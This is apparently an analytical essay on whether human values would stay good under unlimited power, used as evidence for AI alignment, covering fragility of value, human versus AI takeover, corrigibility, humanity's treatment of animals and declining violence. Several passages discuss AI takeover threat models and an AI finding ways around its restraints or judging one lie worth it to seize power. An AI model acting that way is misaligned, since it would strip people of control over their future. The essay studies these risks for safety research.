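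The comparison with machine learning shows how human values could fail, but gives no estimate of how often they would. Dai has asked for research on how large the problem is. Human values did survive the move from small bands to cities of millions, at least well enough for people to live together. But that took many generations, and most people whose judgement failed could do only limited harm. Someone who gained enormous power within a year would have neither protection.

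### The fragility of value

Values that work exactly as they should could still produce a future that everyone else would find worthless. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morality in detail. He imagined minds that had almost all human values but lacked one. A mind that lacked boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted to feel it had made discoveries and helped friends, but did not care whether it really had, would settle for the feelings. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks several such omissions would be fatal, but does not claim that all would.

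In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace listed the fragility of value among the holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity. She replied that the same reasoning would make human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks human. Yet networks trained on photographs produce convincing faces, and almost none are blatantly misshapen, let alone missing a nose. The danger depends on which mistakes a learner actually makes, and leaving out a whole value may be as rare as leaving out the nose.

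The analogy is good evidence about imitation but weaker evidence about optimization. A network that generates faces is trained to produce typical ones. Searching all possible images for the one that a face detector rated highest would be more like Pope's search for the most positive sentence, and the result might not look human at all. A ruler who gave people more of the lives they already enjoy would be doing something like generating typical faces, while a ruler who looked for the best possible arrangement of matter would be doing something like searching for the highest-rated image. Whether a human ruler is safe therefore depends partly on premise 2, the claim that learned values don't push people to extremes.

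Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* gives a shorter list, naming sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. It argues that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only those three. By that standard most human rulers would start in a good position, though a psychopath would lack sympathy.

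### An even deeper atheism

If slightly wrong values would ruin the future, differences between people's values should worry us too. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith points out that the usual extremal Goodhart argument for fragility doesn't limit which differences in values it covers. Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with life in a machine that supplied only experiences. Yudkowsky counts both as ruined futures. If these friends kept their views after careful reflection, then from Yudkowsky's standpoint they would be little better than a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, which is the field's standard example of a worthless goal.

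Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want the least suffering. Carlsmith notes that people in the two groups often think alike and even belong to the same blogging communities. With unlimited power, however, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might also split over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Selfishness produces conflict more directly, since each person wants good things for themselves.

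The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, explains why such differences can stay hidden. People built their moral systems to fit the same everyday judgements, so under nearly all of them giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Alexander compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track before going in opposite directions. He suggests that, if followed far enough, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

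These are caricatures of theories, and most people who saw that their theory led to rats on heroin would reject it. Ordinary values evidently contain more than any of these theories does. But ordinary people disagree about religion, sex and animals even in familiar cases, and there is no reason to expect them to agree more in unfamiliar ones.

Carlsmith takes this logic to an absurd conclusion. Someone who believed that any small difference in values was fatal would trust nobody else with the future, and not even her own later self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. The "atheism" in the title refers to this refusal to trust any other mind with great power. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this extreme version of the view.

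The argument implies that either most humans would be unsafe with unlimited power, judged by one another's values, or value is less fragile than Yudkowsky claimed. Premise 3 requires the second. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both at not killing everyone and at making the future a good place to live. The future might still be good despite differences in values as large as those between people, but not despite the larger differences between people and an AI. Nobody has shown how large a difference is too large.

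### Whether the neglected good can be replaced

A reviewer of the debate between Yudkowsky and Grace observed that fragility is how much an outcome's value changes when the motives of whoever controls it change slightly. How fragile the outcome is therefore depends on which motives change and how.

Suppose a ruler divides resources *R* between two goods, *a* and *b*, and maximizes *a* + √*b*. An extra unit of *a* is always worth 1. An extra unit of *b* is worth 1/(2√*b*), which falls to 1 when *b* = 0.25. So however rich he becomes, he provides 0.25 units of *b* and puts everything else into *a*.

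Now suppose you value √*a* + √*b*. You would split the resources equally, which would be worth √(2*R*) to you, while his choice is worth √(*R* − 0.25) + 0.5. If you value √(*ab*) instead, you would still split them equally, which would be worth *R*/2, but his choice is worth 0.5√(*R* − 0.25). The table shows the value of his choice to you as a fraction of the value of your best possible outcome.

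| Resources *R* | If you value √*a* + √*b* | If you value √(*ab*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 87% |
| 100 | 74% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 71% | 0.1% |

When resources are scarce, he looks like a good ally whichever of these values you hold. As resources grow, the percentage in the first column never drops below about 71%, because more of *a* makes up for the missing *b*. In the second column, *a* is worth little without *b*, so the percentage keeps falling. For example, better food might make up for having less music, but hardly for having no freedom.

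Whether a ruler's small error is tolerable or disastrous therefore depends on whether the good he neglects can be replaced. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive partly because he chose goods that seem irreplaceable, above all consciousness. Many differences between people, such as how much they care about sport or gardens, probably involve goods that are easier to replace.

You can be better off even when the percentage is low. If you value √(*ab*), the ruler's choice is worth 0.43 to you when *R* is one and 500 when *R* is a million. You miss out on nearly all the value his power could have produced, but you still have more than before. You would be worse off only if he destroyed something you already had, for instance by using your home as raw material.

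### Shared nature, saturation and boundaries

The most direct reply to Carlsmith's dilemma is that people are so alike in genes, brains and upbringing that they might reach much the same values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. The two kinds of utilitarian are some evidence against it, since many have reflected on ethics for years and still disagree. However, few people become utilitarians of either kind.

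A more promising reply is that human desires *saturate*, meaning that beyond some point more resources do little to satisfy them. Once a selfish ruler has all he wants for himself and his family, even a faint concern for strangers might decide what happens to the rest. Suppose the ruler in the example maximized ln *a* + 0.01 ln *b*. Like the woman who divided her spending between company and music, he would keep the shares fixed, and about 1% would go to *b* however rich he became. Someone who valued √(*ab*) would then get 20% of her best outcome even at *R* = 1,000,000, instead of 0.1%.

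As with company and music, one strong desire that doesn't saturate would undo this protection. A wish to outrank everyone else might be such a desire, since it can't be permanently satisfied while someone could catch up. Carlsmith also asks whether developers could give AI systems values that saturate, if saturation makes humans safe.

People might be safe under a ruler who wanted very different things than they did, if the ruler respected their boundaries. In the next essay of his series, Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Most people would not do this. Yudkowsky once asked the podcast host Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer run by very slow aliens who practised something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter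 the aliens to escape.

Carlsmith thinks part of this kind of niceness is giving other people's preferences some weight for their own sake. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and store them in their garages. Liberal societies would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors, even though the neighbours might see better uses for the money. A ruler with this attitude would let others keep their lives and homes even when he could easily take them.

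But nobody has worked out exactly where the boundaries are. Carlsmith says it is hard to tell when something becomes someone's property, and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Most of the universe belongs to nobody, so a ruler could claim nearly all of it without taking anything from anyone. He would also decide which abuses justified crossing a boundary, as cruelty to a child does now. If his judgement had failed in the way Dai describes, he might see such abuses everywhere.

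### Dividing power

People already coexist with others whose values they would not want imposed on the universe. Carlsmith attributes this coexistence partly to shared ethics and partly to a balance of power, which means people don't have to find out what their neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators. On this view, the danger comes both from an agent's values and from letting any one agent rule unchecked.

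Carlsmith wrote in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that he still did not see a very strong account of why a balance of power would help if value is fragile. The example of the two goods suggests that it could help because even a small share of power can matter a lot when it is spent on what everyone else neglects. Suppose the ruler who maximizes *a* + √*b* controls 99% of a million units, and someone who shares your values controls the other 1%. The ruler spends his 990,000 on *a*, and your ally spends 10,000 on *b*. If you value √(*ab*), you now get about 20% of your best outcome, roughly 200 times as much as under the ruler alone.

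But your ally must be able to keep that share, which is difficult if the ruler is far stronger and wants it. Someone with power must also care about the neglected good. In Carlsmith's example, machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks divide the world between them, and people would be no safer than under a single ruler.

One reader thought the argument about fragile value implied too much. If you are worse off whenever the world gains powerful agents with different values, then ordinary population growth should be bad for you too, but the reader doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. Another reader answered that people in ordinary life trade with one another and care about one another, whereas Carlsmith was asking what happens when a single agent can rearrange everything. That answer is sound, and population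 growth remains an example of how well people with different values can live together while none of them has unlimited power.

Dividing power may be the best protection against human rulers, but it does not support premise 3. It keeps people safe by preventing anyone from gaining unlimited power, so it works just as well if human values would not stay good with that power.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

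Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), by Tom Davidson, compares an AI taking over the world with a person or small group using AI to do so. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them, whereas developers can monitor an AI closely and try to reward only good conduct.

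But the ruler in either case would not be typical, because most people and most AI systems would presumably not seize power. Davidson is much less certain about AI values than about human ones, and this can reverse the comparison. Suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

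Davidson thinks a simple cutoff like this exaggerates the danger from AI. Whether an agent seizes power depends largely on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. Developers might succeed in making an AI care about human welfare but fail to make it accept human control. If an AI took over, that would be strong evidence that it was disobedient but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

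The human who seized power would probably be unusual too. Davidson expects someone high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Such people often mistreat others because it is useful to them, so a ruler with secure power and abundant resources might behave better than he did while seeking power. But abundance would not remove sadism or a desire for revenge, which Davidson considers more likely in a human than in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

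In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively concludes that AI takeover would be less bad. In a forum discussion of the piece, one participant replied that researchers had considered the question before, and that several had judged human takeover probably better in expectation.

Much of Davidson's case depends on how well current AI systems behave. Like ordinary good behaviour in people, this does not show what happens without supervision. He also warns that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success with little regard for kindness. And his comparison concerns people who would take over the world, so it is little help in predicting how a kind person would rule if she received the same power without seeking it, which is the case the existence proof needs.

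### Safety without values fit to rule

Developers may not need an AI that would make a good absolute ruler. Yudkowsky distinguishes a *sovereign* AI, whose values are so exactly right that people could safely let it shape the whole future without correction, from a *corrigible* one, which has imperfect values but does not take over. In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for something close to the corrigible kind, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough would produce a nearly worthless world, but he denies that safety has to depend on such a goal.

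An honest person drops any plan that involves lying and chooses among the rest on other grounds, usually without searching for the most honest action available. Carlsmith hopes an AI could reject plans to seize power in the same way. He compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which a system can do well even if its idea of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Creating the most cat-like image possible would probably require a much more exact idea.

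People show that such differences need not be dangerous. Bob and Sally may disagree about what counts as honesty in some bizarre hypothetical case, but both can be trustworthy in every situation they actually face. People are not strictly corrigible, since they resist death and brainwashing, but they mostly don't try to kill everyone whose values differ from theirs. This is therefore much better evidence for Carlsmith's modest standard than for fitness to rule, though people have so far met even that standard only with limited power.

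The main difficulty is that a system given an ambitious goal will look for ways around whatever restrains it. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying, or decide that one lie is worth it. Carlsmith says the standard argument implies that even an AI with perfect long-term values and human scruples would take over if doing so were easy and there were many ways to do it. He therefore wants developers to limit what AI systems can do as well as shape their motivations.

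A reader of the essay doubted that scruples would take hold in an AI as they do in people. Much as Byrnes supposes, the reader argued that people keep to their principles largely because they find it rewarding to think of themselves as good. Developers, in the reader's view, mostly reward results, and an AI trained that way might treat a rule against seizing power as an obstacle to its real work. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to trust machines that are smarter than people, and whose motives nobody understands well, to turn down power. He would use earlier, weaker systems, while people can still restrict them, to look for a better method.

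## Humanity's treatment of animals and ecosystems as a test

No one has ever held unlimited power over other people, but humanity has come fairly close with other animals. Hens, for example, cannot bargain, retaliate or vote. Human power over animals has also grown enormously within a few generations, so how people treat them is some evidence about premise 3, the claim that values stay good under great power.

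The test is imperfect. Animals can do little to constrain people, but scarcity still constrains them, since a farmer who gives each hen more room has to pay for it. Some people also use laws and protests to protect animals from other people. The outcome results from billions of separate decisions, so it doesn't show what any one person would do if they alone were in charge. An AI with abundant resources might also have much less to gain from harming people than people have had from eating animals.

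### Farms and fisheries

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is almost 11 for every person alive. The total rose by about 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came next, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

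How these animals live matters as well as how many die, but no official body tracks their living conditions worldwide. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) gives estimates by the Sentience Institute, an American think tank. The institute estimates that about 74% of farmed land animals worldwide live on factory farms, which are large operations that confine animals. Its estimate for the United States is about 99%, including farmed fish. The global estimate is rough because it relies partly on older assumptions without clear documentation.

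Our World in Data (2024) reports that farmers typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, and often castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic. It also reports that chickens grow so quickly that after six weeks many struggle to stand for long. The campaign group World Animal Protection estimates in *Factory Farming* (2025) that farmed chickens live for about 5% of their potential lifespan.

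The number of fish is much larger and less certain, because governments record catches by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, Mood and Brooke (2024) used those weights and the typical size of each species to estimate that people caught an average of between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. More than a quarter were anchoveta, a small fish in the anchovy family. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, nine times as many as in 1990.

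The figure for wild fish leaves out illegal catches and unwanted fish that crews throw back. According to *Fish welfare in a changing world*, commercial fishing can cause severe stress and injury, which fisheries managers rarely consider. Even if someone who doubts that fish suffer much counted each fish as only 1% of a land animal, the low estimate for wild fish would be equivalent to 11 billion land animals a year.

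### Wild animals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. It puts people and domesticated mammals at about 1,100 million tonnes today. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the team works. The historical figures rely on limited data.

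Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that livestock and pets now make up 59% of mammal biomass, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. Poultry outweigh wild birds, though estimates of wild birds' share of bird biomass range from 14% to 44%.

Many wild populations have shrunk within living memory. Price (2026), in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, reports that the vertebrate populations conservation groups monitor fell by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. This does not mean that 73% of the animals disappeared, because the index averages proportional changes. Suppose one population grows from 10,000 to 11,000 while another falls from 100 to 5. There are more animals than before, but the average change is

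√(1.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.23

which is a fall of 77%.

Far fewer species have disappeared completely. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species that have gone extinct, or extinct in the wild, in about 520 years. There are roughly 70,000 known vertebrate species, so that is about 19 extinctions per 10,000 species per century. A common and deliberately high estimate of the natural rate is 2, which makes the recorded rate around ten times as high. The true rate is probably higher, since some species vanish before anyone describes them.

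Many more are at risk. The latest Red List, the main international register of threatened species, lists 50,633 species as threatened, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026), a Serbian news report from December. Most of that increase comes from scientists assessing more species. The threatened share of assessed species is 28%, the same as in 2021.

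### Protection and recovery

People have also given up a good deal for other species. In 2024, protected areas covered about 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of its oceans, although the protections are poorly enforced in many of these areas.

Whales are the best-known case of restraint. Industrial whaling had killed most of the large ones before an international moratorium took effect in 1986, as Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* recounts. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total weight of marine mammals is still about 70% below its level in the 1850s, but has risen moderately in recent decades. In December 2026 the sei whale and the Arabian oryx each moved to a safer category on the Red List, according to Euronews' *La ballena sei y el orix árabe salen del peligro de extinción* (2026). Hunters had wiped out the oryx, an antelope,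 in the wild by the early 1970s, and zoos bred it for release. Holdinghausen (2026), in *Artensterben schreitet voran*, reports that sea fish are also doing better, but river fish are doing badly.

Laws against animal cruelty go back at least to 1822, when the British Parliament banned the cruel treatment of cattle. Every American state now treats serious cruelty to animals as a felony. The European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012.

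Voters have supported some limits on animal farming and rejected others. In 2016, about 78% of Massachusetts voters backed a ban on eggs, veal and pork from tightly confined animals, and about 63% of Californians backed a similar measure in 2018. But in 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, and in 2024, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a proposal to phase out large livestock farms.

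Few people in rich countries avoid meat altogether. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. In India, where religious traditions encourage vegetarianism, 39% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were vegetarian. Restraint toward animals can therefore be common in a fairly poor society if its culture supports it, though Indian vegetarianism is motivated partly by ideas about purity as well as by concern for animals.

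### Cruelty, indifference and by-products

The same dead animal can reflect very different values. Let *b* be what a person gains from an act, *h* the harm it does to an animal, and *w* the weight she gives to that harm. Leaving aside laws and other people's opinions, she goes ahead when

*b* > *wh*

A cruel person has a negative *w*. She wants the animal to suffer, so she would harm it even if doing so left her somewhat worse off. An indifferent person has a *w* of zero and will harm it for any gain, however small. Someone with a small positive *w* refuses to do great harm for a trivial gain, but may still accept that harm for a cheap dinner.

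Very little of the harm on farms comes from cruelty in this sense. A farmer gains nothing from a hen's pain and would probably be glad to spare her if it cost nothing. Cruelty laws suggest that most people are not quite indifferent either. They forbid tormenting animals for no good reason, but often exempt ordinary farming practices, and the main American law on humane slaughter doesn't cover poultry. We might expect a society with a small positive *w* to write laws like these.

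In other cases people harm animals as a side effect. A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat may never think about the frogs. According to *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina*, habitat loss is one of the main threats to species on the Red List. This harm is weak evidence about people's values if they don't know they are causing it, and stronger evidence if they continue after finding out.

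The fear about AI is also a fear of indifference rather than cruelty, since the smile-maker just doesn't care about people's welfare. Humans have treated many animals in much the same way, without having only one value or pursuing it to an extreme. So the weak can still be in danger even if Premise 2 is true.

### What people say, vote for and buy

People's shopping suggests they care less about farm animals than they say. Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) describes a 2017 poll in which 75% of American adults said they usually bought humane products. But the institute estimates that only about 1% of the country's farmed animals lived outside factory farms.

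Some of this gap must come from ignorance, since packaging tends to show green fields. If shoppers sincerely believe their eggs come from happy hens, buying those eggs doesn't show indifference. But the belief is also convenient, and few people check it. Motivated reasoning may explain part of the gap, as with the woman who persuaded herself that a golden laptop would help the economy.

Votes and purchases differ too. Californians had already passed a measure against cages in 2008, with about 63% in favour, at a time when fewer than one in ten American hens lived outside a cage. This looks like hypocrisy, but it can be consistent. An American eats roughly as many eggs in a year as one hen lays. If cage-free eggs cost a shopper *c* more per year, and a year in a cage does harm *h* to a hen, she buys them when

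*wh* > *c*

A law that covers California's 39 million people keeps around 39 million hens out of cages and costs her the same amount. If she considers only her own costs, she should vote for it when

39,000,000 × *wh* > *c*

A concern for animals that is millions of times too weak to change a voter's shopping could therefore still decide her vote. If she also counts what everyone else will pay, the total cost grows in the same proportion as the benefit, and she should vote the same way she shops. Most voters are probably somewhere in between. The Californian and Massachusetts results are therefore good evidence that most people there care about animals to some extent, but not that they care a lot. The Swiss and Sonoma results suggest that support falls when a measure might cost more.

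### Whether wealth and substitutes reduce the harm

Rising incomes have so far mostly increased the harm people do to animals, though people who harm animals mainly for a modest gain might stop once they are rich enough not to notice the cost. According to Sentient Media, the average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022, while pork rose from 7.97 to 13.89 kg. At about 1.7 kg of meat per bird, the extra chicken means about eight more birds a year for each person. A cow provides over a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so someone who replaces beef with chicken to help the climate may cause many more animal deaths.

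There are some signs of a limit. Faunalytics finds that global slaughter is growing more slowly in percentage terms, that the number of cows killed in Europe is falling significantly, and that the wild fish catch is roughly flat. But fish farming keeps growing. Rethink Priorities, a research group, forecasts that people will slaughter roughly 270% more farmed animals a year within a decade. At its recent growth rate, the slaughter of land animals would rise by only about 20% in that time, so nearly all the forecast growth would have to come from smaller creatures such as fish and insects.

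Substitutes could help more than wealth, because they reduce *b*. If a plant-based burger were cheaper and tasted the same, even an indifferent person would have no reason to kill a cow. That has not happened yet. In the United States, plant-based meat made up around 1% of retail meat sales in 2024, after several years of declining sales. Companies can now grow meat from animal cells, but it remains expensive, and Italy and several American states have banned its sale.

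Many people seem to value something about meat that a cheaper substitute doesn't give them. The economists Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk surveyed American consumers, asking them to choose between kinds of burger. At equal prices, about 72% of those who picked a burger chose farmed beef, and most would still have done so if the alternatives had cost half as much. These choices were hypothetical, and better products could change them.

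Whaling shows that substitutes alone may not protect animals. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the mid-nineteenth century, yet whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth. By then they had faster ships and explosive harpoons, and manufacturers had found new uses for the oil, such as margarine. When the moratorium on commercial whaling came, whales were already scarce and their products easy to replace, but a ban was still needed because falling demand had not ended the hunting in time.

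### Survival of the species and welfare of the individual

Whether humanity has passed the test depends on what the powerful owe the weak. Two possible standards are that each species should survive and that individual animals should live well, and humanity could meet either one while failing the other.

| Animal | Has it survived as a species? | How do individuals live? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes, in the hundreds of millions | Well in many homes, often badly as strays |
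| Chicken | Yes, in greater numbers than any other bird | Mostly short lives in crowded sheds |
| Arabian oryx | Yes, after dying out in the wild | Mostly in reserves, with some protection from hunters |
| Passenger pigeon | No, hunters and loggers wiped it out | None are left |

Humanity's record is mixed by the survival standard, but far from the worst possible. People have driven about 1% of known vertebrate species to extinction and put many others at risk, but they have also spent money and given up land to save some of those at risk. The treatment of farm animals is very bad by the welfare standard. Chickens do well by the survival standard because there are so many of them, but their numbers make the welfare record worse.

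Humanity's effect on wild animals is harder to judge by the welfare standard. Most face hunger, disease and predators whether or not people are nearby, so a smaller population doesn't clearly mean more suffering. But those that die in nets or burning forests are worse off.

People hoping for kindness from an AI would presumably want it to meet both standards, because an AI could save the human species by keeping a thousand people in a reserve, or make it more numerous than ever by keeping ten billion in cages. If animal welfare counts, the strong reading of premise 3, that nearly everyone's values stay good under great power, is hard to defend. Most people who have power over farm animals use it, through what they buy, to keep the animals in conditions they would call cruel for a dog.

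### Kindness at a trivial cost

Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that even a very small amount of concern might be enough to save humanity from an AI. He was replying to Nate Soares, who had written in an essay that intelligence does not automatically bring care for other beings. Christiano thinks humans care slightly about what weaker, even powerless, creatures want. In his view, humans kill cows to get something else and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, though cows get only a small part of that.

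The estimate is plausible. A millionth of the world's yearly economic output is about $110 million, and the RSPCA, a British animal charity, receives more than that in a year. Sparing humanity might also take few of an AI's resources. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI controlled all of that light and gave people a millionth of it, they would get about 2,200 times what Earth receives now. One participant in the discussion estimated that sparing Earth would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, and Christiano thought this was roughly right.

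Christiano therefore found it strange to be confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth of this kind of concern, when the one intelligent species we know of has over a million times as much. A mind with many untidy preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose a concern that used so few of its resources. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replied that if so many separate things can produce kindness, it is probably not a fluke.

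Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers will keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness is a handicap in that training, the AI will eventually lose it. Christiano also did not think an AI takeover would be safe. He put the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50%, because an AI might also kill people through war or rapid industrialization, or because it had other preferences about them.

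Soares accepted that an AI with a trillionth of the right kind of concern might well give people an enjoyable future. But he thought there were many ways to care about a weaker being's preferences, and that most would not be good for that being. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes one by one, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It also isn't clear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, since a baby has no opinion about whether to grow up.

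Soares also doubted that humans have the concern Christiano described. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend it on helping them become creatures that understood friendship. The fish that exist now might not welcome the change. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try something else if they saw that their help was unwelcome. Some utilitarians might press on, he said, but most people respect others' wish to run their own lives. Another participant pointed out that anyone worried about doing harm could leave the creatures alone.

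The way people treat animals gives some support to both Soares and Christiano. Owners love their pugs, but breeders have given the dogs faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. This is close to what Soares fears, since the affection is real but is directed at a look that harms the dog. Wildlife reserves are closer to what Christiano expects, because their managers mostly leave the animals to live as they did before.

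By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep people alive, though he thought it might alter them in ways they would hate. He was prepared to say there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would have some preference about existing people.

Farming shows a more basic limit to Christiano's argument. Humanity devotes over a millionth of its resources to weaker creatures and still kills about 300 million cattle a year, because cattle are useful. A tiny amount of concern protects a being only if sparing it requires very little sacrifice. People could rely on such concern from an AI only if they were neither valuable to it as material nor much of an obstacle to its goals.

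### Copying the people who care

Pope gave a different answer to the reader who had objected that people treat animals much worse than one another, replying that nobody was proposing to copy the average person. Some people care a great deal about animals, and a designer could study how they came to care. Another reader, a vegan, added that the task is to make one artificial mind care about weaker beings, which should be easier than reforming a whole civilization.

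Pope expressed the difference in bits, where each bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

which is very little selection. Pope sees the wide variation between people as a reason for optimism, because if the process that produces concern for others had already reached its limit, people would differ much less. This is reasonable evidence that the process can produce more concern than it usually does. It doesn't show how far the process can go beyond the kindest people alive.

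People who give up meat for the sake of animals are a small existence proof within the larger one. They give up food they enjoy for creatures that will never reward or punish them, so neither fear of the animals nor hope of a favour in return can explain their choice. One reader suggested that people support equal treatment for the weak partly as insurance, since anyone may fall ill and lose their power. That could explain concern for disabled people, but not concern for animals, because people don't expect to become animals themselves.

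The vegan reader attributed their concern for animals to something like parental instinct, and noted that even people who eat meat call themselves "cat moms". Parents are another example of kindness toward the weak, because they have great power over their small children and most parents love their children. But if both kinds of concern come from an inborn response to babies, a designer would have to give an AI something similar, as Byrnes argues for the social instincts.

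The small proof has the same weakness as the large one. Giving up meat is a modest sacrifice, and some vegans are surrounded by friends who admire them for it. Nobody has seen what such a person would do with power over every animal on Earth. The people who care most about animals also want very different things for them. On some islands, conservationists poison rats by the thousand to save rare seabirds, which many animal rights advocates think is wrong. Some philosophers would even stop lions from killing gazelles. A designer who followed Pope's advice would have to decide which of these people to copy.

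## Declining violence and widening moral concern as evidence of improvement

Humanity's record with animals counts against premise 3, but many people think the history of how humans treat one another supports it. Over the past three centuries, as people gained steam engines, antibiotics and nuclear weapons, governments abolished slavery, stopped torturing suspects and extended rights to people who had never had any. If people tend to develop better values as they gain power, a mind that learned its values as people do might also become kinder as it gained power.

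The history supports premise 3 only if the improvement is real and came from the values of people who held power. Killing could also have fallen because the police got better or because the victims learned to fight back.

### Pinker's case

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for improvement in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In an interview with Reason, Pinker put the chance of dying violently at about 15% in tribal societies and about 3% in the first states. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen 30-fold since the Middle Ages, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011). In a talk, Pinker estimated that war killed about 60 people per 100,000 each year in the twentieth century, but 0.3 per 100,000 in 2005.

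Governments also gave up cruelties they had long practised. Another talk, transcribed by Amara, includes a timeline of the major countries that used torture in criminal justice between 1625 and 1850. The timeline shows a wave of abolitions in the second half of the eighteenth century. In an essay for Edge, Pinker lists slavery among the practices that people once thought unremarkable. Mauritania, usually counted as the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981.

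The comparison of war deaths exaggerates the decline because the figure of 60 includes genocides, man-made famines and other indirect deaths over a century, while the figure of 0.3 covers only battle deaths in one quiet year.

The estimate for tribal societies has a different weakness. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller told the 80,000 Hours podcast that small groups produce more extreme rates than large ones. A band of 100 people that loses ten in a raid has lost 10% of its population, which almost never happens to a country of millions. Braumoeller found the same pattern in deaths by poisoning in the United States, where some counties had far higher rates than any state. Archaeologists have also accused Pinker of leaving out peaceful groups such as the Hopi. Braumoeller still agreed with Pinker that states make people safer from one another.

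Pinker gives several causes for the decline in violence. Courts and police took over revenge and deterrence, and trade made other people more valuable alive than dead. Travel and literacy led people to see things from other points of view, and education encouraged them to treat violence as a problem to solve. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker calls Enlightenment humanism the closest thing to a unified theory of the decline.

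Not all of these causes support premise 3. Police and trade can improve people's behaviour without changing their values. Education and a wider view of other people are more promising, since they could change what people want. So only part of the decline is evidence of better values, even if all of Pinker's figures are right.

### What sixty years of peace can show

A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, which makes trends hard to detect. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found that among the larger ones, the probability that a conflict kills more than *x* people falls roughly as

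P(*X* > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−1/*ξ*), with *ξ* ≈ 1.5

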